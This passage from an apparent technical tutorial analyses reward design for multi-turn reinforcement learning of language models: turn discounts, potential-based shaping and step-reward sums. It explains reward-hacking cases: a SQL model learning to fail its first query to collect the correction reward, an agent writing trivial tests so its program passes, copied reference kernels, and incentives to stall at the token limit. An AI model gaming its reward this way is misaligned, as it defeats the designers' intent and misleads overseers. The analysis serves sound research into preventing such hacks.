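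| 16 runs of eight turns | 1.10× (82%) | 0.85× (82%) |

Single-turn training produced slightly faster kernels when the model had no chance to revise. With eight turns, multi-turn training produced much faster ones.

### Why the optimal policy does not explain the result

At γ = 0.4, the discounted sum from turn one gives the score at turn eight a weight of $0.4^7$, or about 0.0016. A policy optimal for this sum would accept a much lower score at turn eight for a slightly higher one at turn one. We would therefore expect strong first attempts and little improvement afterwards, but the trained model had weaker first attempts and improved the most.

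The separate returns for each turn help to explain this. With γ = 0.4, policies A and B have these returns:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.64 | 1.60 | 4.00 |

A has the higher return at turn one, so training favours A's opening. But whenever the model chooses B's opening and then succeeds at turn three, that last turn has the highest return in the table, and training strongly reinforces it. Their training, like most discounted training, omits the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, which would multiply this update by 0.16. Each turn's own score therefore counts in full.

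The missing factor matters because a single network writes every turn. Learning to revise one failed kernel into a fast one can also help it after other first attempts, including those it will make once trained. The final model also trained on only four turns, so its gains on turns five to eight must come from a general skill at revision.

γ also affects how noisy the updates are. Suppose a model writes equally good kernels at all four turns, each scoring 1. With γ = 0.8, the summed return falls from 2.95 at turn one to 1 at turn four, because fewer turns remain. With γ = 0.4, it falls only from 1.62 to 1. Baronio and colleagues normalise the returns of all turns for a task together, so these differences enter the advantages. On average, they don't favour one kernel over another, but they make the updates noisier. This could be one reason the sum worked better with the smaller γ.

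Neither the sum nor the maximum quite matches the evaluation, which counts the fastest kernel in each run. Suppose the model has already written a kernel that scores 4 and has one turn left. A safe revision would score 2, and a risky one would score 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The risky revision raises the expected best score to 4.3, while the safe one leaves it at 4. But the return at the last turn does not include earlier scores, so under both forms it is 2 for the safe revision and 1.5 on average for the risky one. Training therefore favours the safe revision, even though it cannot raise the best score. Rewarding each turn only for the amount by which it beats the best score so far would remove this mismatch, because those amounts add up to the best score.

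Baronio and colleagues stopped training at 80 gradient steps and had too little computing power for more exhaustive comparisons. Their ranking of the four settings is useful evidence about kernel writing with many revisions, but weak evidence about other tasks.

### Discounts that shorten the interaction

In some tasks, all that matters is how soon the model succeeds. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) tested turn discounts on a guessing game in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for agents. The environment picks a number from 1 to 50, and after each wrong guess it tells the model whether the number is higher or lower. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with several discount factors. Smaller discount factors led to fewer turns and pushed the model towards binary search, which halves the remaining range with every guess.

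Liu and colleagues give the optimal number of turns as $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6. This is slightly too high as an average, because a guess can be correct before the range has narrowed to one number. Binary search needs 4.86 guesses on average and never more than six.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct guess. At γ = 1, every strategy that always finishes within the turn limit has the same return, so guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on is as good as binary search if the limit is at least 50. At γ = 0.9, binary search has an expected return of 0.67, and counting upwards has an expected return of 0.20.

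Binary search is optimal for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The guess at turn $d$ can be correct for at most $2^{d-1}$ of the possible numbers, and binary search reaches this limit at every turn except possibly the last. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore can't change the optimum in this simplified game. It only changes how strongly training favours short games, whereas in the example of policies A and B it changes which policy is optimal.

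Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO can't use such discounts, because comparing the total rewards of whole interactions effectively fixes γ at 1. They add that researchers who use GRPO tune the maximum number of turns instead to make agents efficient. Their algorithm gives each turn its discounted return and normalises these returns over the batch.

Their objection applies to the undiscounted total, but a designer can discount the reward for success according to the turn on which it came and give GRPO the discounted reward. All turns of an interaction still share one advantage. Baronio and colleagues avoid this by treating every turn as a separate sample, but this means comparing turns that have different histories.

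Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, also extend GRPO with discounted returns for each turn. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solves mathematics problems in up to three turns and can run Python code between them. A correct final answer earns 1, and a turn with a formatting error loses 0.1. They report the following average accuracy on MATH 500 and AIME 2024:

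| Discount per turn | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 45.39% | 45.14% | 46.86% | 46.18% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that a discount of 0.9 is best, but the comparison with 1.0 seems to be confounded. Their full method also gives a wrong answer partial credit if its code resembles the code in correct responses. On both benchmarks, the figures for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run with neither the discount nor the partial credit. Adding the discount without the partial credit lowered average accuracy from 46.18% to 45.29%. These results therefore don't show that a discount of 0.9 improves on no discount.

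### When repairing a mistake earns more than avoiding it

A discount can also keep the model from relying on later turns that it won't have after training. In *Progress-SQL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write database queries in up to four turns, then tested them on a single turn. After each wrong query in training, the model received a diagnosis based on a comparison with the correct query. The deployed model can't receive this diagnosis because nobody has the correct query when the system is in use.

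Zhang and colleagues reward the first correct query with $2\gamma^{k-1}$, where $k$ is its turn and γ is 0.5. They apply this discount inside a single GRPO reward for the whole interaction. When they set γ to 1, accuracy collapsed:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | BIRD Dev | Spider Dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 79.7% |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 84.8% |
| Multi-turn, γ = 0.5 | 64.3% | 87.1% |
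| Multi-turn, γ = 1 | 47.5% | 61.3% |

Without the discount, the model ended up worse than before training. The average number of turns fell and then rose, while the training reward kept increasing. Zhang and colleagues call this unstable optimisation, and say that the model came to rely on the diagnoses instead of improving its first query.

The reward formula suggests a more basic problem. It rewards progress as well as success. If the last query is more similar to the correct one than the first query was, the model receives the increase in similarity, Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it loses 0.25. A model that succeeds immediately has no increase, so the published formula gives it $2-0.25=1.75$ for these two parts. A model that first writes a wrong query that runs, and then corrects it, receives $2\gamma+\Delta$. The other parts of the reward are the same in both cases.

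At γ = 1, the corrected answer earns $2+\Delta$, which is always more than 1.75. Failing first and then correcting the answer therefore earns more than succeeding immediately, so training rewards the model for writing a bad first query even when it could write the right one. The rising training reward fits this explanation, since it suggests that training succeeded in maximising an objective that was wrong for a system with one attempt.

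At γ = 0.5, the corrected answer earns $1+\Delta$, so immediate success earns more unless the correction raises the similarity by more than 0.75. For a more typical increase of 0.3, immediate success earns more when γ is below 0.725. A designer can calculate this limit in a few lines before training. Removing the penalty for a correct first query would help, but at γ = 1 the corrected answer would still earn Δ more.

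Zhang and colleagues tested single attempts, so the ablation does not show that γ = 1 is a poor choice for systems that can revise their answers after similar feedback. The table also shows that multi-turn training can help a single-turn system. With γ = 0.5, multi-turn training beat single-turn training by 3.1 points on BIRD Dev and 2.3 on Spider Dev, although the single-turn variant also lacked the reward for progress.

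### Balancing the first attempt against the best

A designer who wants good first attempts but also wants to learn from repairs can put both into the reward. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, do this for a model that writes kernels for graphics processors in up to three turns. The reward for an interaction is

$$R=\alpha\,s_1+(1-\alpha)\max_k s_k+b ,$$

where $s_k$ is the score at turn $k$ and $b$ is a bonus for success on the first turn or, to a lesser degree, the second. With α = 1, apart from the bonus, only the first attempt counts, and with α = 0 only the best one does. Cheng and colleagues use α = 0.75.

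Without the bonus, policy A's reward is 1 and policy B's is $4(1-\alpha)$. At α = 0.75, the two rewards are equal, so any bonus for early success makes A optimal. In general, giving up one point on the first attempt is worthwhile at this setting only if it raises the best score by more than three points.

The scoring system gives −1 to a kernel that fails completely and at least 1 to a correct one. Ignoring the bonuses for speed and early success, an interaction earns 1 if the first kernel is correct, −0.5 if the model repairs it later and −1 if every attempt fails. A repair therefore recovers a quarter of the difference between the rewards for failure and immediate success.

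The update applies only to the tokens of the first turn, so this reward doesn't directly train the model to make repairs. But it can distinguish between failed first attempts. If all the first kernels in a GRPO group score −1, a reward for the first attempt alone gives them all an advantage of zero. With the added term, a kernel that the model can repair gets a higher advantage than one it can't. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they give up direct training in repair to protect the first attempt, and they use a separate procedure to train the model to repair difficult cases.

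Removing this reward from the training of the 27-billion-parameter model lowered the share of correct single attempts from 88.6% to 83.5%, and the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel in eight attempts from 93.2% to 88.4%. These tests match the goal of a good first attempt, but they measure the benefit of the whole reward and don't show that 0.75 is the best value of α.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the average number of turns fell during training as the reward rose. In Zhang and colleagues' run without a discount, the reward also rose, but the model eventually used more turns. Because the total reward can rise whether the number of turns falls or grows, a designer who needs good first attempts should track the score of the first turn separately.

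### No weight on later turns

The extreme choice is to give each turn no credit at all for what happens later. *MONA* (2025) proposes this as a safety measure, under the name myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each turn, the agent maximises

$$r_t^{I}+r_t^{A},$$

where $r_t^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer looks ahead, but training never passes later rewards back to earlier turns.

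The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several steps to earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program at turn one and the program at turn two, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. If the rewards from both turns are added without weights, the agent does best by writing trivial tests, because they make the second turn easy.

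Suppose an overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.5 and trivial ones 0.3. With no weight on turn two, thorough tests are optimal at turn one. If turn two has a weight of γ, thorough tests are worth $0.5+0.6\gamma$ and trivial ones $0.3+\gamma$, so trivial tests become optimal once γ is above 0.5. If the reward for passing were ten times larger, that threshold would fall to 0.05. With a weight of zero, the size of the later reward makes no difference, so the designer doesn't have to predict how much reward a hack could produce.

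Turn two's reward counts in full at turn two but not at turn one. Multiplying that reward by zero at turn two would instead leave the agent with no reason to write a good program. The weights are deliberately chosen to violate Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistent plans, because violating it removes the incentive to prepare at one turn for a gain at another. Standard GRPO would undo this by giving both turns the same advantage, so each turn needs an advantage based only on its own reward and approval.

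Hacks that fit into a single turn remain possible. At turn two, the agent could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Baronio and colleagues encountered single-turn hacks when some models copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Removing credit for later turns would not have stopped this, because the copied code earned its reward immediately. The researchers blocked it by giving no reward to any response that uses PyTorch's own functions. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff on the grounds that single-step hacks are easier to address than those spread over many steps.

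The overseer's approval can also be wrong, and an action that only looks useful earns as much reward as one that is useful. But the agent gains nothing from a long, opaque strategy unless the overseer approves of its individual steps, and such a strategy is likely to have extra drawbacks.

The drawback is that the agent's foresight now depends on the overseer's. Policy B scores 0 on its first turn and A scores 1, so the overseer has to give B's opening at least one point more in approval before the agent will prefer it. If the overseer doesn't recognise the opening as useful groundwork, the agent chooses A and never reaches the score of 4. The first rule that Baronio and colleagues tried could not credit such groundwork at all, because it gave each kernel only its own score and included no approval. An overseer can supply this credit, but has to judge every turn instead of only the finished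 result. The agent also has no incentive to take a step whose value only later results would reveal.

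## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the optimal policy unchanged

A single reward at the end of a long response provides little information for training, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way. The model may then learn to collect the progress rewards instead of finishing the task. Potential-based shaping prevents this by making the added rewards cancel over a complete response, but weighting them by position can stop them from cancelling.

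### The circling bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

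Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right, the total reward for moving right and then back left rises from −2 to 1. An agent with no time limit can then collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

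We can fix this by numbering the positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in this number to the reward for every move. A move to the right still adds 3 to the reward, but a move to the left now subtracts 3. Going right and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did originally.

A grader's estimate of a language model's progress can fall and rise again, even though the model can't return to an earlier state because its prefix only gets longer. If the model is rewarded for every increase and not penalized for decreases, it earns 0.5 each time it makes a mistake that lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.3 and then corrects it, bringing the estimate back to 0.8.

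### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the remedy works in general. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add the following amount to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Under the conditions below, potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if the potential isn't a good estimate of anything. A poor potential can still slow learning.

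The proof takes one line. Count steps from zero, so that $s_0$ is the starting state and $s_T$ is the state in which the episode ends. The shaped return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The step that reaches $s_t$ adds $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$, and the step that leaves $s_t$ subtracts the same amount. The sum therefore telescopes, leaving only the first and last potentials. If the last potential is zero, shaping changes the return of every episode that starts in $s_0$ by $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the agent can't influence $s_0$. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

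The same cancellation happens from any later state onward, so the expected return after each action changes by an amount that doesn't depend on the action:

$$Q_{\rm shaped}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

As Klassen points out, this equation holds for every policy, not only optimal ones. A policy whose expected return is 0.05 below the best possible is therefore still 0.05 below the best after shaping.

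Ng and colleagues suggested using the best obtainable return from each state, or an approximation to it, as that state's potential. With the exact values, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every mistake has a negative one, so the agent doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode to learn which actions were mistakes. In one of their experiments, an agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the steps remaining, based on how many flags the agent had visited. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that shaping made the agent learn faster.

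### When no other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without the potential form can make a suboptimal policy optimal, unless one makes further assumptions about the decision process. The converse applies when the designer doesn't know where actions lead. If two routes between the same states earn different shaping totals, the difference changes the best choice in some environment.

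Designers of language-model rewards know more than that, because the chosen token determines the next prefix in a single-turn task. But Jenner and colleagues prove that, for discount factors below 1, the potential form is still necessary even when the designer knows which transitions are impossible, provided that different actions can lead to different next states. Text meets this condition, since different tokens lead to different prefixes.

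Potential-based shaping is the only form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged for every possible original reward, but other forms can also leave it unchanged for one known reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the added step rewards total 0.3 for the correct answer and 0.5 for the wrong one. The correct answer still has the higher total, 1.3 to 0.5. If the original rewards had been 0.9 and 0.8, the same step rewards would have given the wrong answer the higher total, 1.3 to 1.2.

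*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) states the exact requirement for language-model agents trained on process rewards. At every history, each action that is optimal for the process reward must also be optimal for the final outcome. This includes tied actions, because a policy can choose a bad action that ties with a good one and still be optimal for the process reward. Checking the requirement directly requires knowing the optimal actions, which training is usually supposed to find. The potential form is useful because it doesn't require this knowledge.

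### The discount has to match

The γ in the shaping reward must be the γ of the return. Suppose a trainer uses an undiscounted return, as most language-model training does, while the shaping code uses 0.99 per token. The shaping total is then

$$0.99\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)-0.01\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The last term subtracts 1% of the potential at every intermediate token. Suppose a correct response has 300 tokens and a potential of 0.5, and a wrong response has 50 tokens and a potential of 0.2, with both potentials constant until the end, where they drop to zero. The correct response receives 1 for its answer, but the mismatch subtracts about 1.50. The wrong response receives nothing for its answer, and the mismatch subtracts about 0.10. Without the starting potential, which is the same for both, their returns are about −0.50 and −0.10, so the wrong answer is optimal.

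The penalty is largest for long responses that look promising throughout. A designer who sees responses get shorter after adding shaping should check for this mismatch first.

### The final potential has to be zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$. The agent therefore prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

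Grześ had earlier proposed a different fix, setting the last shaping reward to zero. He now shows that this doesn't work, because the total still includes the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between responses. The last shaping reward has to be $-\Phi(s_{T-1})$, which cancels that potential.

The potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. For a language model, this includes responses that reach the token limit. Code that sets the potential to zero only after an end-of-sequence token creates an incentive never to finish. Suppose a grader rates an unfinished solution at 0.9, although the model would complete it correctly only 60% of the time. The model then earns 0.9 by running into the limit, compared with an average of 0.6 for finishing.

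With γ = 1, the final potentials only have to be equal, because a shared value adds the same constant to every return. In Klassen's row of positions, the goal has a potential of 9, but this doesn't change the optimal policy because every episode ends there. With a discount, a shared value other than zero would be multiplied by $\gamma^T$ after $T$ steps, so it would affect which episode length is best.

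Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that when final potentials are zero and only reaching the goal is rewarded, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, so the agent can't tell from the returns which failures came close. They therefore keep nonzero final potentials and train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. This requires an algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions, which PPO and GRPO can do only to a limited extent. A designer who trains a single model and wants near misses to receive a higher return than other failures has to accept a changed objective.

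### The constant-total test

For text, when γ = 1 and the states are prefixes, added step rewards are potential-based with a final potential of zero exactly when their total is the same for every complete response to a given prompt.

One direction follows from telescoping, since the total is always $-\Phi(s_0)$. For the other, suppose the added rewards $F_t$ have the same total $C$ for every complete response to a prompt. Give the prompt a potential of $-C$, and give every later prefix the potential

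$$\Phi(s_t)=-C+\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}F_k .$$

The prefix contains everything that happened before it, so this sum is a function of the prefix. The difference between successive potentials is $F_t$, and the potential at the end is $-C+C=0$. Any step rewards that depend only on the prefix and the newest step are differences of some potential, namely the amount earned so far, so whether shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged depends entirely on the potential's value at the end.

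Consider two responses with three steps each, whose potentials are a grader's estimates of the chance of success:

| | Prompt | After step 1 | After step 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Response D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

The shaping rewards are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.9 for C and 0.1, 0.1 and −0.4 for D. Both totals are −0.2. Several small changes to the code make the totals differ:

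| Rewards added at each step | Total for C | Total for D |
|---|---|---|
| Change in potential | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| The new potential itself | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Increases only | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Change in potential, last step left out | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Change in potential, first step left out | −0.8 | −0.3 |

It is easy to leave out the first step by starting from the grader's first score and never scoring the prompt. This subtracts the potential of the model's first step from its return, so a promising opening lowers the return. The same problem occurs with potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Forbes and colleagues describe how Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) keep the guarantee for such potentials by adding the potential back when the agent chooses an action. Ordinary sampling from a language model does not include this correction.

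Averaging the shaping rewards over steps also fails the test. A total of −0.2 becomes −0.067 per step in a three-step response and −0.02 in a ten-step response, so the longer response receives a higher reward. Giving every prompt a potential of zero solves this problem, because the total is then zero at any length.

The test is to log the added rewards separately from the original ones, sum them for each of many responses to the same prompt, and compare the totals. The sample should include wrong, very short and truncated responses, because mistakes in the added rewards often affect only unusual endings. A difference larger than rounding error shows that the added rewards aren't potential-based. Matching totals in a sample don't prove that the rest match, so the algebra should be checked too. If the discount factor is below 1, the totals should be discounted. In multi-turn tasks, the totals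 must match no matter what the tools or users reply.

### Shaping under a KL penalty

Potential-based shaping also leaves the KL-regularised optimum unchanged. In a single-turn task, shaping adds the same constant $C$ to every return for a prompt. This multiplies the weight of every response by $e^{C/\beta}$, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

For multi-turn tasks, we can use the token-level values $q$ from the recursion of Clavier and colleagues. Suppose that shaping lowers every value at the next prefix $s'$ by $\Phi(s')$. The soft maximum there falls by the same amount, which cancels the $\Phi(s')$ in the current shaping reward and leaves

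$$q_{\rm shaped}(s,a)=q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The final potential is zero, so the argument extends by backward induction from the end to every prefix. The potential $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every token that can follow $s$, so it doesn't affect their probabilities. If the environment replies at random, both copies of $\Phi(s')$ are averaged over the same replies, so they still cancel.

The penalty also makes the constant-total test stricter, because in a single-turn task any difference between the totals of two responses changes their relative probabilities. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-total response over the other by $e$, or about 2.7.

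### What shaping can still change

Potential-based shaping has no effect on standard GRPO, because it changes the total reward of every response in a group by the same constant, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns different credit to different steps.

PPO does this through its critic. With shaping, the prediction error at step $t$ becomes

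$$r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

which is the ordinary error for a critic that predicts $V+\Phi$ instead of $V$. A good potential therefore acts as a head start for the critic. Once the critic has learned to predict the shaped returns accurately, its own predictions absorb the potential and the head start disappears.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that store a value for each state and action, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial values include the potential. This explains how shaping can speed up training without changing the optimal policy. A model may therefore train better with shaping even if the shaped objective is no better.

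### Why position weights break the cancellation

Now suppose the designer multiplies the shaping rewards by a weight schedule. With γ = 1, collecting the terms for each potential gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}w_t(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t)=w_{T-1}\Phi_T-w_0\Phi_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(w_{t-1}-w_t)\Phi_t .$$

When the weights differ from step to step, the potential added on reaching a prefix and the potential subtracted on leaving it don't fully cancel, so a fraction of each intermediate potential remains in the return. If the weights are equal, the intermediate potentials cancel. Multiplying only the shaping terms by a common factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged even with a KL penalty, because the shaping still adds the same total to every response, whereas multiplying the original rewards by a common factor can change the optimal policy under that penalty.

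With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, response C has a weighted total of

$$1(0.6)+0.5(0.1)+0.25(-0.9)=0.425,$$

while D has a weighted total of 0.05. Both totals were −0.2 without the weights. C now gains 0.375 over D purely because its intermediate prefixes looked more promising. At β = 0.1, this multiplies C's odds against D by about 43.

The effect is worse if the weights also apply to the outcome reward. Suppose D gives the correct answer and gets an outcome reward of 1, while C gives a wrong answer and gets 0. Without weights, D's return is 0.8 and C's is −0.2. The weighted schedule multiplies the outcome reward at step 3 by 0.25, so D's return becomes 0.30 and C's becomes 0.425, which makes the wrong answer optimal.

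Shaping favours responses with high intermediate potentials when the weights fall, and those with low ones when the weights rise. Under rising weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the shaping totals are −0.70 for C and −0.325 for D, so D leads by 0.375. A designer might choose rising weights to emphasise late progress, but they also reward responses whose estimated chance of success stays low until the end, because high early estimates from the grader lead to a larger deduction later.

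The formula also bounds the effect of the weights. Let $T$ be the maximum length. If the potentials lie between 0 and 1, the final potential is zero and the weights only fall, the leftover sum lies between 0 and $w_0-w_{T-1}$, so the shaping totals of two responses to the same prompt can't differ by more than $w_0-w_{T-1}$. The same limit applies to rising weights, with the sign reversed. In the example the limit is 0.75, so a wrong answer can't earn more than a correct one if the outcome reward of 1 stays outside the schedule and there is no KL penalty. The model could still lose accuracy if it has to give up some probability of success to reach higher potentials.

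These problems come from weighting rewards. Weighting the update instead avoids them, because the potentials cancel when the algorithm computes the advantages, before it applies the weights. (Update weights can still change what the model learns through its shared parameters.)

### Putting the weight inside the potential

The repair is to weight each potential before taking the difference:

$$F_t=w_{t+1}\Phi_{t+1}-w_t\Phi_t .$$

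Each weighted potential now appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and with a final potential of zero the total is $-w_0\Phi_0$ for every response. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the rewards are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response C | 0.200 | −0.175 | −0.225 | −0.2 |
| Response D | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.100 | −0.2 |

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proves that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the potential depends on time as well as on the state. The shaping reward is then $\gamma\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$, where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent reaches the two states. For an ordinary prefix, the older theorem is enough, because the prefix determines its own position and $w_t\Phi$ is therefore a function of the prefix. The newer result is needed when the context doesn't show the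 position, as with an agent that periodically replaces its history with a summary.

Many trainers multiply the whole step reward by $w_t$ after adding the shaping. If the weights are positive, the designer should then add

$$\frac{w_{t+1}}{w_t}\,\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t$$

before the multiplication. The ratio $w_{t+1}/w_t$ takes the place of the discount factor. For the schedule 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which is a discount of 0.5, this gives exactly the form that Ng and colleagues proposed. It also works for schedules that aren't discounts. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the ratios are 2 and 1.5, and both C and D have a total of −0.1. If a weight is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the shaping has to be added after the multiplication.

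The repair only prevents the shaping from changing the optimal policy. If the schedule also multiplies the original rewards, the optimal policy is the one for the weighted original rewards, which may differ from the one for the unweighted rewards. In the example where only D is correct, the repaired returns are 0.05 for D and −0.2 for C, so D again has the higher return, though by a smaller margin than before.

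The repair also changes what the step rewards mean. Response D's estimated chance of success rose from 0.2 to 0.3 at step 1, but its reward is −0.05 because the weight on the potential halved at that step. If a designer wanted to give larger rewards for early progress, the repaired rewards may no longer do so. The guarantee holds even when the rewards are unintuitive, but such rewards might be less useful in training.

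### Potentials that change during training

A potential often comes from a model trained alongside the policy, such as a critic, so it changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko note that earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential for each state. Their result also covers changing potentials, provided that the shaping term uses the same value for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it.

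In code, the potentials can fail to cancel if the program grades the same prefix twice. Suppose the grader rates C at 0.8 after step 1, and the program uses that value in the first shaping reward. If the grader is then updated and the program queries it again for the second shaping reward, it might return 0.7, which makes the total 0.1 too high. A grader whose scores vary randomly between queries causes the same error even if it is never updated. The program should query the grader once for each prefix and store the score.

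Even with correct bookkeeping, two responses to the same prompt may have different shaping totals if the prompt's potential changed between them. Suppose the potential is 0.2 for half the responses in a GRPO group and 0.5 for the rest. Their shaping totals are −0.2 and −0.5, so the first half gets higher advantages for reasons unrelated to response quality. Scoring the whole group with one version of the grader avoids this, as does giving every prompt a potential of zero.

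Devlin and Kudenko's result concerns the optimal policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to starting the learner with different initial values, so its effect isn't limited to where learning starts. Bahrpeyma (2026) writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the relationship between how fast the shaping changes and how stable the learner is remains unresolved.

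A potential also must not depend on what the model writes later. If a grader reads the finished response and then assigns a potential to the prompt, the total $-\Phi(s_0)$ varies with the response, so the guarantee no longer holds. Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on many other things, including the history of training, but their conversion methods require that no added reward depend on later actions.

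### Can any reward become a potential?

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, claimed to convert any helpful step reward into one that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The method learns a second value function from the negative of the desired reward and uses it as a potential that depends on the state, the action and time. Once this function has converged, the shaping reward equals the desired reward on average.

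In their grid-world experiment, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid and received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. When the bonus was added directly to the reward, the agent got stuck in a cycle and its performance got worse over time. With the conversion, the agent learned faster than one without a bonus.

According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that the conversion doesn't always preserve the optimal policy. The first action in an episode remains optimal, but later ones may not. The original derivation subtracts the initial potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$ from the value of each action and sets that potential to zero so that the correction disappears. At later steps the learned potential is no longer zero and differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

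The constant-total test suggests the same conclusion. If the converted reward matches an arbitrary desired reward on average, its expected total differs between policies whenever the desired reward's total does. Adding it therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as adding the desired reward directly. The grid-world experiment showed that the method could help on one task, but it couldn't establish the guarantee.

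Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed multiplying the shaping reward by a coefficient that falls steadily from 1 to 0 before training ends, so the last part of training uses only the original reward. This coefficient changes over training but is the same for every step of a response at any given time, whereas a weight schedule varies with position in the response. The method can work with any step reward, but training has to continue long enough without the shaping reward to correct any bad behavior learned from it.

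Forbes and colleagues convert bonus rewards into a form that does pass the test. In the simplest version, without a discount, the agent receives each bonus as usual, and the last step subtracts their sum. If a response earns bonuses of 0.6 and 0.1, the last step deducts 0.7, leaving a net bonus of zero. They also consider versions that deduct each bonus after a fixed delay.

Cancelling the bonuses can also remove much of their benefit. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these conversions and the fading method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None of them did better than a plain exploration bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The paper's alternative lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. This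 method preserves the optimal policy in theory and beat the plain bonus in the game, but it relies on a critic's estimates of which action is best, so errors in those estimates can weaken the protection.

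## Step rewards in training: how sums are exploited and what replaces them

Most process rewards are not potential differences. A grader scores each step and the trainer adds up the scores, so the total depends on the quality of the steps and also on their number, which the policy controls. If one kind of step reliably scores 0.5, two more of them add as much reward as a correct answer worth 1, and only the length limit bounds the sum.

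### What a sum of step scores makes optimal

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on mathematics with a process reward model (PRM), a grader trained on human judgements of individual reasoning steps. They report the PRM's scores for a wrong nine-step solution from training, in which the first three steps only plan the solution and the other six carry it out.

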